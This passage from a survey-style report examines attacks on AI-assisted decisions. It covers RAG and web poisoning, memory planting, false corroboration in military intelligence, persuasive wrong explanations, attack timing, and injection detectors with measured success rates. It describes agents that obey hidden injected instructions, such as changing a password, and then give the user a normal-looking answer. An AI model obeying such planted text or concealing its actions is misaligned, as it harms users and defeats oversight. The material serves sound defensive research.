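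In the tests, a document needed a retention of about 0.70 to get through reranking reliably. With the smallest pieces tested, documents made by the PoisonedRAG method had a median retention of 0.32, and none reached 0.70. Cutting the documents into pieces separated the text that got them retrieved from the text that carried the false answer.

Nie and colleagues then wrote documents in which every piece contained both the topic of the question and the false answer. These retained a median of 0.81 at the same size, and only 7% fell below 0.70. This attack is adaptive, meaning it was designed with knowledge of the obstacle. It also requires more resources, either open models similar to the target's or access to the reranker's scores.

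Attack success also depends on which model answers, although newer models aren't clearly safer. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios against each of five models. The attacks succeeded in 7 of the 15 against GPT-5.3, 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, resisted the attacks about as well as GPT-5.3. With so few scenarios, only Llama 4's result is clearly different from the others.

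The same paper found that changing the search method is an easy way to obstruct its attack, which depends on the search returning particular documents together. This happened in 38% of attempts when the search used embeddings alone and in none when it used a hybrid method. Hybrid search usually combines embeddings with keyword matching, so an attacker who knew the system used it would presumably write documents to suit both.

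A low attack success rate doesn't show that the answers are right. If a defence stops the assistant from recommending the attacker's antivirus program but leads it to recommend another bad one, or to give no answer, the attack counts as failed but the office manager is no better off. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) proposes keeping four matched answers to every question, so that testers can see which errors a defence prevented, which it introduced and how it affected answers that nobody had attacked.

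### Pages that research agents already read

Planting false material on the open web is harder than adding a passage to a database. A new page has to outrank existing pages, and the attacker can't predict the search terms chosen by deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report from the results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found a way around both problems. For many topics, differently worded questions lead agents to the same Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to, so the attacker only has to find such a page and post a comment.

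Researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites with user-generated content. One YouTube video turned up for 11 questions about product comparisons. Without changing anything on the live web, the researchers then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the snippet from one frequently retrieved page.

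If $E$ means that the altered snippet reaches the agent and $M$ that the report mentions the invented product, then

$$\Pr[M]=\Pr[E]\times\Pr[M\mid E]$$

because no report mentioned the product unless the agent had received the snippet. These are the two conditions from PoisonedRAG again, measured on the web. For Co-STORM, the snippet arrived in 60.6% of runs and about half of those reports mentioned the product, so the attack succeeded in 30.7% of all runs. Across the three systems, exposure ranged from 57% to 76%, and the share of exposed reports that mentioned the product from 38% to 51%. When the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, the invented product still appeared in 30% to 53% of exposed reports, although the added text made up at most 4% of the thread.

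The topic made a large difference. Once exposed, the systems mentioned an invented roadside assistance service in 67% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Questions about weight-loss supplements were hard to attack because few editable pages came up repeatedly. In a separate test with 460 questions about little-studied supplements, about 10% of Co-STORM's reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

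The figures may be too high for a real attacker, because the researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own searches, which an outsider can only approximate by searching for the same topics. But they always put the text at the end of the snippet or thread, where it is least likely to be read, which may have lowered the figures. They did not attack commercial systems, because that would have meant publishing false content. Instead they counted citations, and found that 12.1% of those in Gemini Deep Research's reports pointed to user-generated content, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's system therefore seems much less exposed to this route, though it may read pages that it doesn't cite.

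Attacks succeed more often when a bad page is forced into the search results. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes SafeSearch, in which Dong and colleagues inserted one unreliable website into real search results across 300 test cases. The attack succeeded in up to 90.5% of cases, and misinformation that was hard to verify did the most damage, as the code-review experiments would suggest. *Breadcrumbing*, also in the survey, found that agents that follow up and cross-check often dilute the influence of a single planted page. Success rose significantly when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every search and make the entries support each other.

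*FORGE* (2026) extends this to attackers who spread a whole false narrative over several documents, and measures their success by how much of it reaches the final report. A reader who checks the report's citations may not discover the deception, because agents' requests to websites have recognisable features and, according to the survey, a site can use them to send the false version to the agent and a clean one to the reader.

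### Optimising for recommendations

Some attempts to influence AI recommendations are ordinary marketing. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) shapes web content so that AI systems retrieve and cite it, much as search engine optimisation does for conventional search. Aggarwal and colleagues found that statistics, quotations, citations and authoritative language can all affect whether a source appears in a generated answer, according to a summary by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech. For example, an antivirus maker that publishes real test results in a form that software can easily read helps buyers as well as itself.

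The authority test can separate much of this work from manipulation. The maker has the authority to state its program's price and features, but not to pose as an independent customer or to decide for the office manager which program is best. An invented review on Reddit is therefore manipulation, and so is a hidden instruction to recommend the program. Authoritative wording that adds no facts is as hard to classify as unsupported praise in a résumé, because sellers have always tried to sound authoritative and few buyers would call that an attack.

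Competition pushes sellers towards the worse methods. The survey of research agents describes experiments from 2025 in which instructions embedded in web pages changed what AI search systems recommended. Every site owner has a reason to embed instructions whatever the others do, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. If all the antivirus makers do it, none gains much over the others, and the office manager gets worse advice. Hidden instructions in résumés likewise lost nearly all their value once most candidates used them.

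How much sellers gain in practice is unclear. Marketers' claims that GEO raises profits rest on anecdotes and case studies. Search Engine Journal cites a SparkToro report that AI brand recommendations vary across nearly every query, so a company that sees its product recommended after editing its website can't conclude that the edit worked. To find out, it would have to ask the same questions many times before and after the change.

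### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users and apply them in later conversations. A company that gets into this memory no longer has to compete for a place in each search. Microsoft (2026) found companies attempting this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

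Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links in email traffic. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Some requests were meant to store whole passages of advertising, not just to gain the system's trust. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company needs no technical skill to add one.

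These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the text or whether anyone received a different recommendation. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

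Planted memory fails the authority test more clearly than most GEO, because only the user can say which sources they trust. It may also evade defences that mark outside text as untrusted, since the request arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft adds that trust in a site could extend to its comment section, where strangers can write. Users can open the assistant's list of saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

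### Many reports with one origin

Several sources that agree are stronger evidence than one, provided they could have been wrong independently. Suppose an intelligence analyst puts the chance that a building is an enemy command post at 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9. Three reports then arrive, each four times as likely to appear if the building is a command post as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, the odds become

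$$\frac{1}{9}\times4\times4\times4\approx7.1$$

which is a probability of about 88%. If all three repeat a single original report, the analyst should multiply by four only once, and the probability is about 31%. A system that treats any site above 80% as a target would therefore select the building in error. If the enemy would have planted the original report whether or not the building was a command post, it contains no information, and the probability should stay at 10%.

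One attacker wrote all five planted passages in PoisonedRAG. Generating a separate answer from each passage and then taking a vote doesn't help when most of the passages are planted.

Even reports traced to different sensors or authors can all be wrong because of a single deception. A satellite, a drone and a passer-by with a phone may all record the same inflatable tank. A fault in one device wouldn't affect the others, but the decoy can mislead all three observers. The analyst has to ask whether one opponent could have arranged what the reports show, as well as whether the reports copy each other.

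### Intelligence and military decision support

Military systems combine many sources of this kind. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an illustrative system that merges intercepted messages, satellite images of vehicles and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets with confidence levels. An adversary who knew the system weighed these three indicators could, without access to the software, place decoy vehicles at an empty site, transmit false radio traffic nearby and post reports of troop movements from invented local accounts. Because the sources would support each other, a system that treated them as independent would rank the site higher with each one.

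The adversary could also combine decoys, false signals and carefully arranged real equipment so that neither AI nor human analysts can make sense of the data, as an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, suggests. In NIST's terms, this attacks the system's availability, whereas the false command post attacks its integrity.

False corroboration can arise without enemy action. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warn that a platform may flood the data stream with readings from one sensor in one area, and that people and computers then rely on those readings too much. If the sensor is badly calibrated, all its readings contain the same error. The brief also lists enemy deception and gaps in commanders' knowledge of their own forces as causes of skewed data.

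Open sources are a particular worry because anyone can add material to them. MP-IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* notes that two US officers on exercises used language models to search open sources and prepare intelligence reports. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) argues that AI-run accounts and fabricated news will corrupt such sources, and he wants trained people on the ground to supply structured observations as a check. He does not measure the effect on any military system.

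The volume of propaganda online is a poor measure of its effect on AI answers, because false content matters only if the system retrieves and accepts it. Mochizuki and colleagues, cited in the Cornell Tech paper, found that about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions pointed to user-generated content. Propagandists can therefore reach these systems by posting such content, but the figure doesn't measure how often they change an answer.

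Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the US military has already used AI to help combine intelligence and prioritise targets in its war on Iran, in which it struck more than 13,000 targets. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that 20 people in an Army corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. A smaller team has fewer people who might notice that an intelligence picture is too consistent.

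There is much less evidence that an enemy has deceived such a system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the technical failures they list, including manipulation through misleading inputs, have occurred in experiments with advanced AI models and could plausibly affect military operations. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, expects adversaries to spoof sensors and warns that large volumes of noisy data could confuse commanders. Her report, produced with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, draws on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, so it offers informed forecasts rather than demonstrations. She also argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that interference has graver consequences once operations depend on these systems.

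A lack of public cases is weak evidence that the attacks don't happen. Militaries have reasons to keep both successful deceptions and failures secret, and Kunertova notes that interference with a complex system can be hard to tell from a malfunction. Outsiders can't test the systems either. Probasco and colleagues say they lack exact information about how the products they survey work internally.

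Chinese military writers treat deception as a problem for their own side too. Defense One (2025) describes a 2024 Chinese study of how underwater vehicles could detect and ignore acoustic decoys. It also describes an article in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* that warned commanders against depending on technology and recommended adding deception to simulations so that they practise recognising and overruling bad AI advice.

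## Manipulating how people read and use the output

*PLA Daily* recommended training commanders to overrule bad AI advice, which assumes that they can recognise it. Employers, courts and marketplaces make the same assumption when they have someone review an AI system's output before acting on it. In the earlier hiring example, the recruiter rejected four of the 12 manipulated applications that made the shortlist, so review stopped a third of them. An attacker can try to reduce that share by influencing what the reviewer sees and how much they trust it.

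### Over-reliance on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a recruiter interviews a weak candidate because the software ranked him third. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as invented skills in a résumé, because the software didn't flag it.

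A meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. If doctors would otherwise misjudge 20% of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. They would still judge most cases correctly, so their review has some value even when the advice is wrong.

Over-reliance is partly a sensible response to a system that is usually right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained over-reliance by the way people divide their limited attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) and heard similar accounts. One user checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another started checking again only after the AI cited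 an article that didn't exist.

Dissanayake and colleagues then gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect or code that visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt confident. Some had run only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. A manipulated recommendation is more like the hidden defect, because the attacker wants it to look normal.

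### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the system in the refund dispute accepts the buyer's false claim and gives a supervisor this summary: the item arrived damaged, the buyer paid $175 for repairs, policy adds repair costs, so refund $1,074.99. The reasoning is consistent and the arithmetic is right. But the summary omits that the order record authorises only $899.99, and the supervisor can't infer this from the rest of it.

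A missing fact is harder to notice than a false statement, which a careful reader may catch if it contradicts something else on the page. To find the missing fact, the supervisor has to know that an order record exists and decide to open it. In the forensic experiment with the rhinoceros photographs, the model's mention of the planted note gave the examiner a reason to look further, which a summary without the note would not have done.

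### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Many systems give reasons for their recommendations so that people can judge them. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether an attacker could use those reasons to preserve trust in a wrong answer. They recruited 205 people from a US university and an online work platform. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with the AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

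Participants relied mainly on the explanation in about 65% of cases. Their average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. People who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling the answers apart, averaging 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all cases, a wrong answer lowered trust by a little under 0.4 points, so participants had some ability to detect errors.

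The kind of question made a large difference.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, all subjects | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Human review may therefore be weakest in the cases where an organisation most wants an AI system's help.

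Fan and colleagues varied the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout, giving 126 possible combinations. The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing. They cited publications or statistics, kept a neutral tone and either reasoned step by step or reframed the question. Flattery and emotional appeals usually did worse than a neutral tone. With only about 50 wrong answers per combination, the exact ranking is unreliable, but the advantage of citations appeared in nearly every subject.

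Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much trust the explanations added. Some participants may simply not have known the answer. Participants rated their trust instead of making a decision, so the study has no decision flip rate. Most were not professionals in the subjects concerned, and professionals might be harder to mislead.

The attacker in this study controls how the system writes its explanations, for example by changing its prompt or rewriting the text before users see it. This requires much more access than shaping a submission, since a job applicant can't edit the employer's software. But an outsider may be able to influence the explanation indirectly. If a model accepts the invented service report in the camera dispute, it will probably cite the report as its reason for denying the refund, and the reviewer will see a neutrally worded explanation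 backed by an apparently authoritative source.

### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who faces the same reviewer repeatedly can also choose when to attack. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who wants people to stop relying on a good AI system and doesn't care which decision they make.

The researchers first asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. In the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered five photographs so that the AI got them wrong. One group had random photographs altered, and a second group had ones that people usually feel sure about altered. In ten further tasks with no attacks, the second group agreed with the AI less often. The effect was statistically significant but small, and there was no clear difference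 on a second measure of reliance.

Lu and colleagues then built a model that decides when to attack. It treats the person's trust as a hidden state that changes from task to task and affects whether they accept the AI's advice. Before each task, the attacker:

1. estimates the person's current trust from their past acceptances and rejections
2. predicts how confident the person will feel about the next task
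3. compares the expected benefit of attacking and not attacking, including the effect on upcoming tasks
4. attacks if the extra benefit exceeds the cost, then updates the estimate from the person's response.

The attacker's total utility is

$$U=w_aN_{\text{accept}}+w_rN_{\text{reject}}-cN_{\text{attack}}$$

where each $N$ is a count, $w_a$ and $w_r$ are the values of an acceptance and a rejection, and $c$ is the cost of an attack, such as the risk of discovery. In the simulations, an acceptance was worth nothing, a rejection was worth 0.5, and an attack initially cost between 0 and 0.3.

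One of their simulations has two types of people, whose acceptance rates make a simple example. The last column is half the fall in the acceptance rate, because each rejection is worth 0.5.

| Person | Confident in own answer? | Accepts without attack | Accepts under attack | Gain from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Yes | 90% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Trusting | No | 80% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Sceptical | Yes | 40% | 30% | 0.05 |
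| Sceptical | No | 20% | 10% | 0.05 |

Suppose an attack costs 0.20 and the attacker initially thinks that either type is equally likely. On a task where the person feels confident, the expected gain is $0.5\times0.35+0.5\times0.05=0.20$, which only covers the cost. The attacker waits and sees the person accept the AI's advice on such a task. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person is trusting rises to

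$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.4}\approx0.69$$

The expected gain on the next confident task is now about 0.26, so the attacker attacks. If the person had rejected the advice, the probability would have fallen to 0.14 and the expected gain to about 0.09, so the attacker would have held back.

With the same figures, an attacker who never attacks gets 4.25 on average from ordinary rejections over 20 tasks, half of them confident ones. Attacking every time lowers this by 1.25, attacking at random half the time lowers it by about 0.63, and attacking on every confident task leaves it unchanged. An attacker who knew each person's type, and attacked only trusting people on confident tasks, would gain 0.75, or about 18%, over the best of these fixed schedules. An attacker who has to learn the type from behaviour can expect to gain between zero and 0.75.

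This example leaves out changes in trust. If an attack also made the person 30 percentage points more likely to reject the next piece of advice, that would add 0.15 to its value, and some attacks with no immediate net benefit would become worthwhile. In Lu and colleagues' full simulations, the adaptive strategy beat all the fixed schedules when the penalty for each attack was moderate. It did about as well as attacking every time when the penalty was low, and about as well as never attacking when it was very high. These gains come from simulated people, although one version of the simulation used behaviour learned from the bird experiment.

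Obvious errors make people less likely to follow an AI's later advice, which hinders an attacker who wants them to follow wrong advice. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) model this case in *Position*, without human participants. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the person is wrong 10% of the time, and an attack on trusted advice always produces an error. With one attack in ten tasks, the average error rate is 19% if the attack comes first and 28% if it comes last. The attack succeeds once either way, but an early attack makes the person stop using the AI, which was less accurate than they were. Waiting therefore helps an attacker who wants many bad decisions, but not one who wants a particular decision.

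In the same model, an attacker who can attack twice does better by leaving a gap between the attacks, so that the person's trust in the AI can recover. A second attack straight after the first has no effect, because the person has already stopped following the AI.

Both timing models give the attacker far more access than an applicant or a buyer has. The attacker in Lu and colleagues' model has full knowledge of the AI model, can alter its inputs throughout a series of tasks, and sees whether the person accepts each answer. A job applicant sends one file, though a supplier who submits invoices every week might learn a little about a reviewer's habits.

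### Attacks behind a normal answer

An AI agent can carry out an attacker's instruction and still give its user a normal answer. For example, an assistant asked to total last month's spending might read an instruction hidden in a transaction record, change the user's password and then report the correct total. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) call this a covert success in *Will the User Ever Know?*, and an overt success if the answer mentions the extra action. The attack success rate includes both.

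One study tested several kinds of injection on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The attacker controlled only text that the agent retrieved while working, such as an email or a transaction record. The agent's final answer tended to describe whatever it had done last. In most covert successes, the agent had returned to the user's task after the attack, while in most overt ones it had stopped. The researchers then designed an injection that encouraged the agent to return to the user's task.

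| Model, no defence | All successes | Covert successes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |

A different injection succeeded about as often on Llama, in 32.1% of runs, but was covert in only 2.6%. The attack success rate alone would have made the two look similarly dangerous.

Blocking suspicious text and checking whether each action serves the user's request both cut the new attack's success rate on all four models, but putting markers around retrieved text left it unchanged or slightly higher on three of them. Attacks that got past a defence could still be hard to notice. On Llama, checking each action cut the success rate to 5.2%, but 4.1% of all runs were covert successes. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may resist more of these attacks. Another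 AI model decided whether each answer revealed the attack, although people who checked its decisions broadly agreed with them. Lee and colleagues looked only at the final answer, but a user could still discover the attack by opening the agent's log of actions or later noticing that the password had changed.

### Correct answers put to the wrong use

Even a model that answers every question correctly can contribute to a wrong decision. *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that decides whether someone's credentials allow them to operate a machine. One component extracts the facts from a record, a second writes a question about them, Jev answers it, and a third component interprets the answer for the software that grants or refuses permission. The attacker controls one of these three components but can't change Jev, its replies or the final rule.

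In one test, the attacker moved the expiry date in the extracted facts by up to five days. Jev judged the altered facts correctly, and the system wrongly granted permission in all six targeted cases. In another, the attacker reversed the question to ask whether to withhold permission. The software still treated "yes" as approval, so correct answers led to wrong approvals in 11 of 12 cases. The attacker could also reuse a genuine answer given before a record update made the person ineligible, and this worked in all 12 cases.

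An automated auditor given only the reused question and answer accepted all 12 cases, because the answer was correct for the old record. An auditor given the whole history, including the updated record, caught all 12. A human reviewer who sees only a model's question and answer also lacks that history.

Each attack also had a specific remedy. Comparing the extracted facts with the record blocked all six altered dates but also rejected 3 of 36 honest cases. Checking that "yes" meant approval blocked every reversed question, whereas checking whether the question matched the policy let 11 wrong decisions through. Dong and colleagues built these small, invented cases to show what could go wrong and didn't test how an attacker would gain control of a component.

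### When human review helps

People can use AI advice well even when some of it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

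The sources helped the physicians when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing but misleading sources may also have been harder. Nobody was trying to deceive these physicians, but an attacker who can plant a source could supply the kind of support that changed their minds, and several planted sources could provide false corroboration.

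Access to original documents therefore helps most when the attacker doesn't control them. In the refund dispute, the supervisor needs the order record, because a link to the buyer's evidence would only repeat the claim. Checking also has to be reasonably easy. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer was easier than doing the whole task. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

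*Trusting the Tool* cites research which found that asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study worked in this order, but no group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show how much the order helped. A 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. That result concerns overall performance, and deciding first may still help a reviewer notice when a manipulated answer differs from their own.

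The evidence on time is less consistent. People told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were in a hurry, and a supervisor with ten seconds per case probably could not open the order record. But *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which reliance fell. Extra time probably helps only if reviewers have something useful to check and a reason to check it.

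Hiring is harder because a recruiter can't form an independent view of 400 applicants without giving up most of the time the software saves. The employer could instead ask recruiters to read a random sample of the rejected résumés without seeing their scores. This would reveal a system that regularly rejects good candidates, but it would probably miss a single manipulation. If one strong applicant lost her place to a manipulator, a sample of 20 from the 390 rejected résumés would have only about a 5% chance of including hers.

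## Detecting manipulation in the submitted material

A recruiter can't search 400 files for hidden text, but software can before a model reads any of them. Some detectors look for text that a person wouldn't see. Others examine the wording or test how the text affects a model. All of them have trouble detecting plausible false claims written in ordinary, visible text.

### Looking for text that people can't see

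In the hireEZ study, Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, which the company now uses in its products. The Hybrid Cascade Detector starts by measuring four properties of every piece of text in a PDF.

| Measurement | Result that counts as suspicious |
|---|---|
| Font size | Below about 4 points |
| Distance between text and background colours | Below 15 |
| Variation in pixel brightness where the text should be | Standard deviation below 3.0 |
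| Ink density, the share of pixels that differ from the background | Below 1.5% |

A colour consists of amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, and the colour distance is the straight-line distance between two such sets of numbers. Off-white text at (250, 250, 250) on a white page at (255, 255, 255) is suspicious because the distance is only

$$\sqrt{5^2+5^2+5^2}\approx8.7$$

The last two measurements use the rendered page, so they can also detect text that has a normal colour in the file but does not appear on the page.

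Only about 2% of résumés contain anything suspicious by these measurements. The detector sends the suspicious excerpts to GPT-5, which classifies each as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident. The detector flags a résumé if GPT-5 classifies at least one of its excerpts as manipulative.

The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer instead turns each page into an image, extracts the text from the file and gives both to GPT-5. The model lists any extracted text that is missing from the images and judges whether someone hid it deliberately. This should catch some tricks that the four measurements miss, such as the altered font described earlier. That font displays a harmless notice in a normal size and colour, so the measurements would show nothing wrong, but the extracted text wouldn't match the notice.

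The comparison is much slower and more expensive than the cascade. It takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and a hundredth of a cent. For 200,000 résumés, the comparison would take about 1,380 hours and cost $2,680, while the cascade would take 75 hours and cost $20.

### How often the hireEZ detectors were right

Both detectors returned a result for 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés in the applicant-matching dataset. Most of the failures were timeouts in the comparison, typically on unusually long files. An employer needs a rule for files that a detector can't finish checking, because letting them through unchecked would reward anyone who submits a very long one. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time.

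They then checked a sample of the results by hand.

| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cascade flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the comparison flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The detectors agreed on 99.4% of the résumés, but mainly because most résumés are clean. Of the 878 that at least one detector flagged, both flagged only 59%.

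Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Applying the hand-checked rates to all the flagged résumés gives

$$\text{cascade: }\frac{517+0.60\times276}{793}\approx86.1\%\qquad\text{comparison: }\frac{517+41}{602}\approx92.7\%$$

Recall, the share of manipulated résumés that a detector catches, is much less certain. If the two detectors together missed nothing, the dataset contained about 724 manipulated résumés, of which the cascade caught 94% and the comparison 77%. But finding nothing in a sample of 100 doesn't rule out hidden text in 3% of the unflagged résumés. If 3% did contain it, there would be about 1,800 more manipulated résumés, and the cascade would have caught only 27% of the total.

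The cascade's false alarms came from decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers. The comparison's false alarms often came from the model, which sometimes flagged plainly visible text as missing from the page. It was more likely to make this mistake or overlook hidden text in long documents.

An employer could run the comparison only on résumés that the cascade has flagged. For the roughly 2,000 such résumés across both hireEZ datasets, this would add about 14 hours and $27. Nearly all the remaining flags would be correct, since the hand check confirmed all 100 of the résumés it covered that both methods had flagged. However, the employer would lose about a quarter of the real cases that the cascade had found.

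### Detectors that read only the text

General-purpose detectors take plain text from any source, so they can't detect whether a sentence was visible on the page. They use three main methods.

A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from examples of honest text and known attacks. PIGuard and Meta's PromptGuard are both trained classifiers. They can detect an attack only if it resembles those in their training data.

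PromptArmor instead prompts an ordinary LLM to check the material for injected instructions, which it identifies as those that conflict with the user's task or look malicious. If the LLM finds one, it copies it out, and software deletes the matching passage. The agent can then carry on with the task.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents handle simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the detector, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the contaminated items and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. When the same model worked as the agent without a defence, at least one of four standard attacks succeeded in about 55% of the scenarios. A model can evidently recognise an injected instruction when asked to look for one, yet follow such an instruction while doing another task.

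The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 could not interpret the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of the contaminated items. Adding a definition cut the miss rate to 16% but raised false alarms from 0.06% to 11%. The smallest Qwen3 model tested wrongly flagged 63% of the clean items, or missed 76% of the contaminated ones when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind.

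*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tells a model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows, which is the submitted material. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the material has probably distracted it. The researchers trained this model to be easier to distract, so that even a weak injection would disrupt the test. The training alternates between finding injections that get past the detector while still controlling the main model, and adjusting the detector to catch them. In their own tests, DataSentinel wrongly flagged almost no clean text and missed at most 7% of attacks.

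### Why false claims get through

An applicant might write "ten years of Python" on a résumé that should say five. The phrase resembles text in thousands of honest résumés, so a trained classifier has nothing unusual to detect. It contains no instruction for PromptArmor to find, and it does not stop DataSentinel's model from returning the key. Hiding the phrase in white text makes no difference to these detectors, because they receive the same words either way.

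Liu and colleagues found DataSentinel less effective when the attacker keeps the system on its original task and only changes the answer, which is usually the attacker's goal in decision support. The Amazon benchmark showed a similar gap between commands and false facts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that checking inputs is inherently limited against subtle injections. Its evidence comes from a tool that matches fixed text patterns, so it doesn't establish the same limit for every detector. Still, exposing the false claim of ten years requires independent evidence, however well a detector reads the text.

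Zhang and colleagues compared three general detectors on 10,000 hireEZ résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. The counts below follow from their precision and recall figures.

| Detector | Manipulated résumés caught, out of 100 | Honest résumés flagged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 |

About one in ten of the résumés that the cascade flagged in this dataset contained an instruction, so a detector that caught every instruction and nothing else would find about ten of the 100. PromptArmor and PromptGuard each found close to that number. DataSentinel found most of the manipulated résumés only because it flagged nearly everything.

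The comparison shows that the general detectors miss most of the hidden text that applicants actually use. It can't show how much better the hireEZ detectors are, because both had already flagged all 100 manipulated résumés and so would score 100% recall on this test by construction.

### Long documents

Most tests of injection detectors use material much shorter than a résumé or scientific paper. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes). The injected text was written to look like a message from someone in authority. In a paper, for example, it was written as if the conference's organising committee had already accepted the work and was demanding a score to match.

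On real papers and résumés, four of the nine detectors flagged either every document or none. The other five did as follows.

| Detector | Honest résumés flagged | Attacked résumés missed | Honest papers flagged | Attacked papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 27% | 0% | 53% | 9% |
| DataSentinel | 94% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PIShield | 0% | 74% | 0% | 42% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 33% | 2% | 56% |
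| Prompt Guard 2 | 49% | 0% | 68% | 0% |

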